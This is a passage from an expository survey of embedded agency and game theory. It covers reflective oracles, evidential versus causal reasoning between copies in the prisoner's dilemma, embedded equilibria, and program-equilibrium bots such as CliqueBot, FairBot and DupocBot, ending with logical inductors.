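Suppose a player currently gives probability p to the other being a copy. Compared with defecting, cooperating raises by p the probability that the other cooperates. The other's cooperation always adds 2 to the player's payoff, so this is an expected gain of 2p. Cooperating also lowers the player's payoff by 1, whatever the other does. The player therefore cooperates if p is above one half.

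Let m_k be the prior probability that a strategy from the distribution defects in each of the first k rounds against an opponent who does the same. If the players are copies, the probability of k rounds of mutual defection is m_k. If their strategies are independent, it is m_k squared. By Bayes' rule, after k such rounds,

p = α / (α + (1 − α)m_k).

Suppose that m_k is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2^-k, so a tenth of the distribution's weight is on strategies that would defect forever. If α is 0.2, p rises from 0.2 to 0.31, 0.43 and 0.54 over the first three rounds. The players defect in those rounds and cooperate from the fourth round on. In each later round, copies are at least as likely to act alike as independent strategies are, so p stays above one half as long as the players keep acting alike.

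If α is 0.05, p never rises above 0.345, and the players defect forever. In general, they eventually cooperate if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the limit of m_k. Otherwise, they always defect. The players are copies in both cases, so the prior alone determines whether they cooperate. The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a large α, because a universe with two copies has about half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

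The example also assumes that both players break ties by the same fixed rule, which ensures that they always act alike. Machines with a reflective oracle can't generally follow such a rule, and two copies that face a tie may receive different answers from the oracle. If they acted differently even once, each would conclude that the other was not a deterministic copy. A prior that also included randomizing copies would allow for such differences, but each player's action would then be weaker evidence about the other's.

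### Equilibria between similar agents

Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the paper defines new equilibrium concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player chooses the best action according to its own conditional beliefs, and those beliefs assign the right probabilities to everything that actually happens. The players may disagree about what would follow from actions they never take. The paper defines the probabilities conditional on those actions by taking limits of beliefs that give every action a positive probability, as in the example of the two agents that slip.

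An embedded equilibrium also requires all players to evaluate untaken actions using the same distribution over universes, which specifies how their strategies depend on one another. If the strategies are independent under this distribution, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If two copies always act alike under it, they can cooperate. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some choice of this distribution.

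The paper proves a convergence theorem like Kalai and Lehrer's. In a repeated game with known payoffs, suppose the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. Then for any ε above zero, from some time on, their strategies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε, except that the beliefs may be wrong by up to ε. If all players also start with the same mixture of universes, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. The shared mixture matters because some subjective embedded equilibria don't produce the same play as any embedded equilibrium.

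When players don't know the game, even ordinary Bayesian agents can cooperate. In the repeated example, such an agent eventually cooperates if its prior probability that the environment copies its action is above the same threshold, m/(1 + m). The agent is wrong about why the other cooperates, but as long as both keep cooperating, it sees nothing that contradicts its belief.

The paper proves that for any game and any deterministic strategies, some beliefs make those strategies a subjective embedded equilibrium. These may be dogmatic beliefs, in which a player expects disaster if it deviates. An embedded agent can expect disaster even if deviating would not cause it, because the agent may take its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

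### The reflective universal inductor

An embedded agent needs a class of hypotheses that includes universes containing agents like itself. The paper shows that machines with a reflective oracle provide such a class. An agent with an ordinary Solomonoff prior, such as the one Wyeth and Hutter studied, has a class of hypotheses that does not include its own behaviour.

The paper also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor ρ that averages over machines that can consult an oracle about ρ. Given a bit b, a threshold p and the sequence of bits so far, the oracle reports whether ρ's probability that the next bit is b is above or below p. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only when that probability equals p. The paper proves that such a predictor exists for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below, but leaves open whether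 it is unique.

The new predictor is closer to Solomonoff's because it leaves out the probability that a machine never halts. A reflective oracle divides that probability among the possible outputs.

It also has two disadvantages. First, its definition includes a particular prior, so all agents must share that prior, whereas one reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Second, for each output bit, a machine must set a limit on its oracle calls before making any. An exact best response can require unlimited calls, so the agents only approximate one, planning further ahead and more accurately over time.

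Agents of either kind approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in which their private observations can correlate their actions. The proofs don't show that the agents cooperate, because mutual defection can also be such an equilibrium.

Agents that always plan the same number of steps ahead have no such guarantee. Some of them never learn to respond optimally to their own beliefs, even when those beliefs contain a grain of truth. This counterexample also applies to Self-AIXI and refutes the conjecture that Self-AIXI would behave well except with some exotic classes of hypotheses. According to the paper, Cole Wyeth had independently pointed out this failure, without a rigorous proof, in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, a post about evidential agents that use a reflective version of Solomonoff induction.

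### The case for defecting

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that causal decision theory is right for an agent outside the system it models, because that agent's actions really are interventions. An embedded agent's decision is an event in the universe. If the agent treats its decision as an outside intervention, it ignores evidence and predicts less accurately, and two copies get payoffs of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

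A causal theorist can accept all the evidence and still recommend defection, because the agent's action may reveal what the copy will do but doesn't affect it. If the copy cooperates, defecting earns 0.4 more, and if the copy defects, defecting earns 0.2 more. Pairs of cooperators get more than pairs of defectors, but only because each has a cooperative opponent, and either cooperator would have received 1 by defecting alone. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem, and causal theorists give the same answer to both.

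A different example makes evidential reasoning look worse. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in a rich universe or a poor one, and action b always gives 0.1 more reward than action a. In the rich universe, a gives 0.8 and b gives 0.9, and the agent's program chooses b 10% of the time. In the poor universe, a gives 0.1 and b gives 0.2, and the program chooses b 90% of the time. If the agent chooses a, it is probably in the rich universe, and its expected reward is 0.73. If it chooses b, its expected reward is only 0.27. An evidential agent therefore chooses a, giving up 0.1 because a is evidence that it is in the rich universe, even though its choice can't change which universe it is in. It could correct this mistake only in a repeated version, where the first reward would reveal its universe and it would then switch to b.

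Causal theory has an awkward consequence too, because its advice changes once the copy exists. If an agent can choose its program before it is copied, the choice affects what both agents do, so even a causal agent would choose a program that cooperates. After the copy is made, causal theory advises each agent to defect if it can still change its mind. The paper cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed for other cases in which causal theory leads to choices that are inconsistent over time. A causal theorist can reply that these are two different decisions, since choosing the program determines both agents' actions, while the later choice determines only one.

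## What happens if the agents do not share an oracle

The results about games assume that all the agents consult the same reflective oracle. Such an oracle's answers are correct for machines that consult it, but they can be wrong about how those machines behave with a different oracle. Two agents with different oracles can therefore mispredict each other even if neither makes a reasoning error.

### Two oracles in one game

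Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. Let 1 stand for the choice A. By the same calculation as for player 1 in matching pennies, each player's machine, E₁ or E₂, outputs 1 with the probability that the other player chooses A.

The game has three equilibria: both choose A, both choose B, or both toss a fair coin. Each equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle, by the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues. So one oracle, the A-oracle, answers 1 to both players' queries, and another, the B-oracle, answers 0 to both.

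Suppose player 1 has the A-oracle, player 2 has the B-oracle, and each has the other's source code. Player 2's code queries the oracle about E₂. Player 1's model of the world answers that query with the A-oracle, so player 1 is certain that player 2 will choose A, and chooses A too. Player 2 is equally certain that both will choose B, and chooses B. Their choices don't match, so they get nothing, whereas two players tossing coins would match half the time.

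Both oracles meet the definition of a reflective oracle. Player 2's program would output A if it ran with the A-oracle. Player 1 wrongly assumes that it does run with that oracle, and could not discover the mistake by studying the code more closely, because the difference is in the oracle that the code consults. The mistake does no harm in a single round of matching pennies, where every reflective oracle makes both players toss a fair coin.

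### Translating one oracle into another

Player 1 can avoid the mistake if a program with access to the A-oracle can estimate the B-oracle's answer probabilities to any precision. Player 1 can then replace every oracle call in its model of player 2 with a call to this program, which draws an answer with the right probability. The model now behaves exactly like the real player 2, so the A-oracle's answer gives player 1 a best response to player 2's actual behavior. If player 2 can likewise simulate the A-oracle using the B-oracle, each player best-responds to the other, and they play a Nash equilibrium.

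The players therefore don't need identical oracles. But each must know which oracle the other uses and have a program that computes its answers.

If every machine could query both oracles, the two oracles would have to be parts of a single fixed point, which amounts to sharing an oracle.

An agent can't always use its own oracle to compute the answers of another agent's oracle. Some reflective oracles can decide whether ordinary programs halt, but the limit-computable ones can't. An agent with a halting-deciding oracle can compute the answers of a limit-computable one, but not the reverse.

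### What repeated play can repair

Players who learn from experience can start out knowing nothing about each other's oracles. Every computable strategy belongs to every reflective class, so if player 2 keeps choosing B, player 1 soon learns this and chooses B too.

Coordinating is harder when both players adapt at once. Suppose each expects the other to repeat its last move. After a round of A against B, player 1 switches to B and player 2 switches to A, and they continue to mismatch forever. Smarter players would notice the pattern but might still fail to coordinate. If both players are deterministic and their programs are identical except that A and B are swapped, they choose opposite actions in every round.

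Kalai and Lehrer's theorem rules this out if each player's actual strategy belongs to the class that the other considers possible. The theorem isn't about oracles, but for players who are Bayesian over their own reflective classes, its condition holds if each oracle's answers can be computed from the other's. Such a translation must exist, but neither player has to know it. A prior over all machines includes the machines that perform the translation, so repeated play can make up for not knowing it.

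Suppose only one player can predict the other. Player 1's oracle solves the halting problem, player 2's is limit-computable, and player 1 knows player 2's program and oracle. In the game with A and B, player 1 can predict player 2's choices and go along with them. In matching pennies, if player 1 wins when the coins differ, it can compute how likely player 2 is to show heads and play the opposite of the likelier side. It then wins every round in which player 2 doesn't randomize.

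Player 2's forecasts may look reasonable even as it loses. Suppose it forecasts with Kusum's predictor, which is calibrated on every sequence, and cares only about the current round. Its forecasts must then approach one half, because player 1 never shows heads when player 2 considers heads more likely. But player 2 acts on even a tiny difference, so if it gives heads a probability of 0.501, it shows heads and loses. Tossing a coin would win half the time, but player 2's forecast makes showing heads look slightly better. None of the convergence theorems rules this out, because player 1's strategy may lie outside player 2's reflective class.

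### Who might share an oracle

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They consider it at least distantly plausible that people reason somewhat like oracle machines. People treat one another as having roughly equal computing power, and since that power is limited, their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how this reasoning stops, but the model doesn't explain why it should stop the same way for everyone.

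*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls the result of sharing an oracle "precomputed consistency". The agents' beliefs are consistent with each other because the oracle's answers come from a fixed point found in advance. The paper's reflective universal inductor depends on the same assumption, and the paper leaves approximate mutual prediction without a precomputed fixed point to future work.

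Wyeth and colleagues accept the assumption for a single agent that predicts itself. More speculatively, they suggest that it might also hold for subagents within one mind or members of a common culture. The parts of a mind could consult the same component. A culture has no such component, but its conventions could supply shared answers, and a finite game may need agreement on only a few queries. Drivers in one country, for example, agree on which side to drive on. Drivers from countries with opposite rules who meet on an unmarked road are like the players with the A-oracle and the B-oracle.

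Wyeth (2025) is more favourable in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, and considers reflective oracles a reasonable model for agents of similar intelligence reasoning about each other. But similar intelligence doesn't guarantee that agents share an oracle, because one halting oracle is enough to compute both an A-oracle and a B-oracle.

Unlimited computation would not solve the problem for superintelligences built independently. Suppose each used a halting oracle to follow Leike and colleagues' tree search to its limit. The search depends on arbitrary choices, such as how to number the machines, how to order the queries and which table to try first. Different choices can lead to different oracles, all of them correct, and more computation gives no reason to prefer one.

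A shared principle for choosing an oracle, such as choosing the cooperative one in HiLo, might help in some games. But when matching on A gives the same payoff as matching on B, a principle that treats the two labels alike can only have each player flip a fair coin, so they match half the time. In the Battle of the Sexes, each player would want a principle that favours the meeting place it prefers.

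The agents would therefore need some common history or a chance to communicate. The search program is a finite text, so one agent could send it to the other. Agents without a halting oracle would also have to agree on when to stop the search, because they can't tell when its guesses have settled. Agents using time-limited oracles would need a similar agreement, since these oracles can also have more than one consistent set of answers. Each agent would also need some assurance that the other used the oracle it had announced.

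An agent could check this by reading the other's program. But agents that can read each other's programs can coordinate in other ways that don't require an oracle.

### Programs that recognize each other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one.

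The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs of the previous section, two CliqueBots get 0.6 each. A player who submits any other program faces a defector and gets at most 0.2, so the pair is an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proved that with such programs, any payoffs that the players could get by randomizing independently are possible in a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as possible, which is 0.2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

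Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call CliqueBot equilibria extremely fragile. If two communities write slightly different versions of CliqueBot, the two versions defect against each other. CliqueBot compares its text with the other program's, so it can cooperate without predicting what that program will do. To cooperate this way, the players must have the same text, see each other's code and be committed to what they submit.

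### Cooperation by mutual proof

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues made cooperation depend on what a program does rather than how its code is written. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. FairBot's definition implies that if C is provable, then C is true. Löb's theorem states that if a proof system can prove this conditional, it can prove C itself. Both FairBots therefore find a proof of C and cooperate.

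The theorem's proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then C". Suppose S is provable. Then the system can prove this conditional, and it can also prove that S is provable by checking the proof of S. Together these give a proof of C, so C is true by FairBot's definition. So if S is provable, then C, which is equivalent to S. The system can carry out this argument too, so it proves S, and C follows.

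A search for a proof may never end, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied programs that look only for proofs of at most k symbols. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds such a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large enough. The proof fits into k symbols because it does not need an endless chain of "I can prove that you can prove". If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

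CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled how it fares against DupocBot by proving that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and in their proof system it also turns any proof into another of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects. The result, which has been checked in the proof assistant Lean, holds for every k.

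Neither program predicts the other. DupocBot finds no proof that CupodBot will cooperate, so it defects, and CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot will defect, so it cooperates. Both predictions would have been correct, but neither has a proof of at most k symbols. Searching for proofs about each other can lead programs to cooperate when a suitable proof exists, but it doesn't give them a general way to predict each other.

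The players must see each other's code and be able to reason in a common proof system. This is a weaker requirement than a common oracle, because two proof systems that prove only true statements can't disagree about what a program outputs, whereas two reflective oracles can. For FairBots, the systems needn't be identical, as long as both contain a common core, such as Peano arithmetic, and the core can prove that both systems contain it.

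Duclaux and colleagues also examine programs that have only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Without randomization, program equilibria then have exactly the same outcomes as equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect, because either could switch from cooperation to defection without the opponent's program detecting the change.

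Proofs can also be hard to find. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) relaxes the requirement for a proof by using language models as approximate interpreters of the opponent's program.

### Simulations that stop at random

Two programs that simulate each other run forever because each simulation starts another. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a solution that ends the chain at random. His program cooperates without simulating its opponent with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and does what the simulated opponent does.

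When two such programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first again, and so on until one simulation cooperates without running another. Each level above copies that action, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. If a player submits a program that always defects, the opponent cooperates only 5% of the time, and the defector's average payoff is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, compared with 0.6 for mutual cooperation.

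Unlike CliqueBot, this program treats any two opponents the same if they behave the same. It can also predict its opponent to a limited degree, since each simulation is a random sample of what the opponent would do. This works only if the opponent's program halts when simulated and cannot detect that it is in a simulation.

The two players also need suitable default actions. In the game with A and B, suppose each player uses its default with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates the other and copies its move. If both defaults are A, they always match. If player 1's default is A and player 2's is B, then

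a = 0.05 + 0.95b and b = 0.95a,

where a and b are their probabilities of choosing A. The solution is a ≈ 0.513 and b ≈ 0.487, so they match only about half the time. A common default does the same work here as a common oracle.

The method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and their number can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. A program finds the first number below ε on the list, and that number's position determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program gets the list with some of the first entries removed, which brings it closer to the stopping point, so the process ends.

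Simulation-based programs can support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff if the players share this randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs cannot reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem without it, and exactly which outcomes they can reach is an open question. A public list of random numbers, drawn after the players have submitted their programs, is much easier to supply than a common oracle.

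### Logical inductors

These three methods mainly produce cooperation or other agreed outcomes. Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, instead make predictions. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs will output, and revises those probabilities as it runs.

A logical inductor works like a betting market. Each day, it gives every statement a price between 0 and 1, which serves as the statement's probability. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, and the inductor must set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

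To meet this condition, the inductor combines the traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. The inductor only needs approximate prices, so it can find them by an ordinary search, without an outside oracle.

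Logical inductors also handle the liar paradox much as reflective oracles do. Suppose each day has its own statement, which is true exactly when its price that day is below 0.3. At a price of 0.25 the statement would be true and traders would buy it, while at 0.35 it would be false and they would sell. Over time, the price of each day's statement on that day approaches 0.3.

An agent could use an inductor to forecast an opponent whose program takes too long to run. If the opponent's program always plays A, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to A in round n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof for that round takes far longer to find. If no polynomial-time trader can tell the opponent's moves from fair coin tosses, this probability approaches 1/2.

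Two agents with inductors don't need the same prices. Each needs the other's source code and a sound proof system that can establish what programs output. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long learning takes. They don't ensure cooperation, since an agent that uses its forecasts to choose a causal best response still defects in the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of the game with A and B, agents whose inductors have different early prices can fail to coordinate, just as the two oracle agents did.
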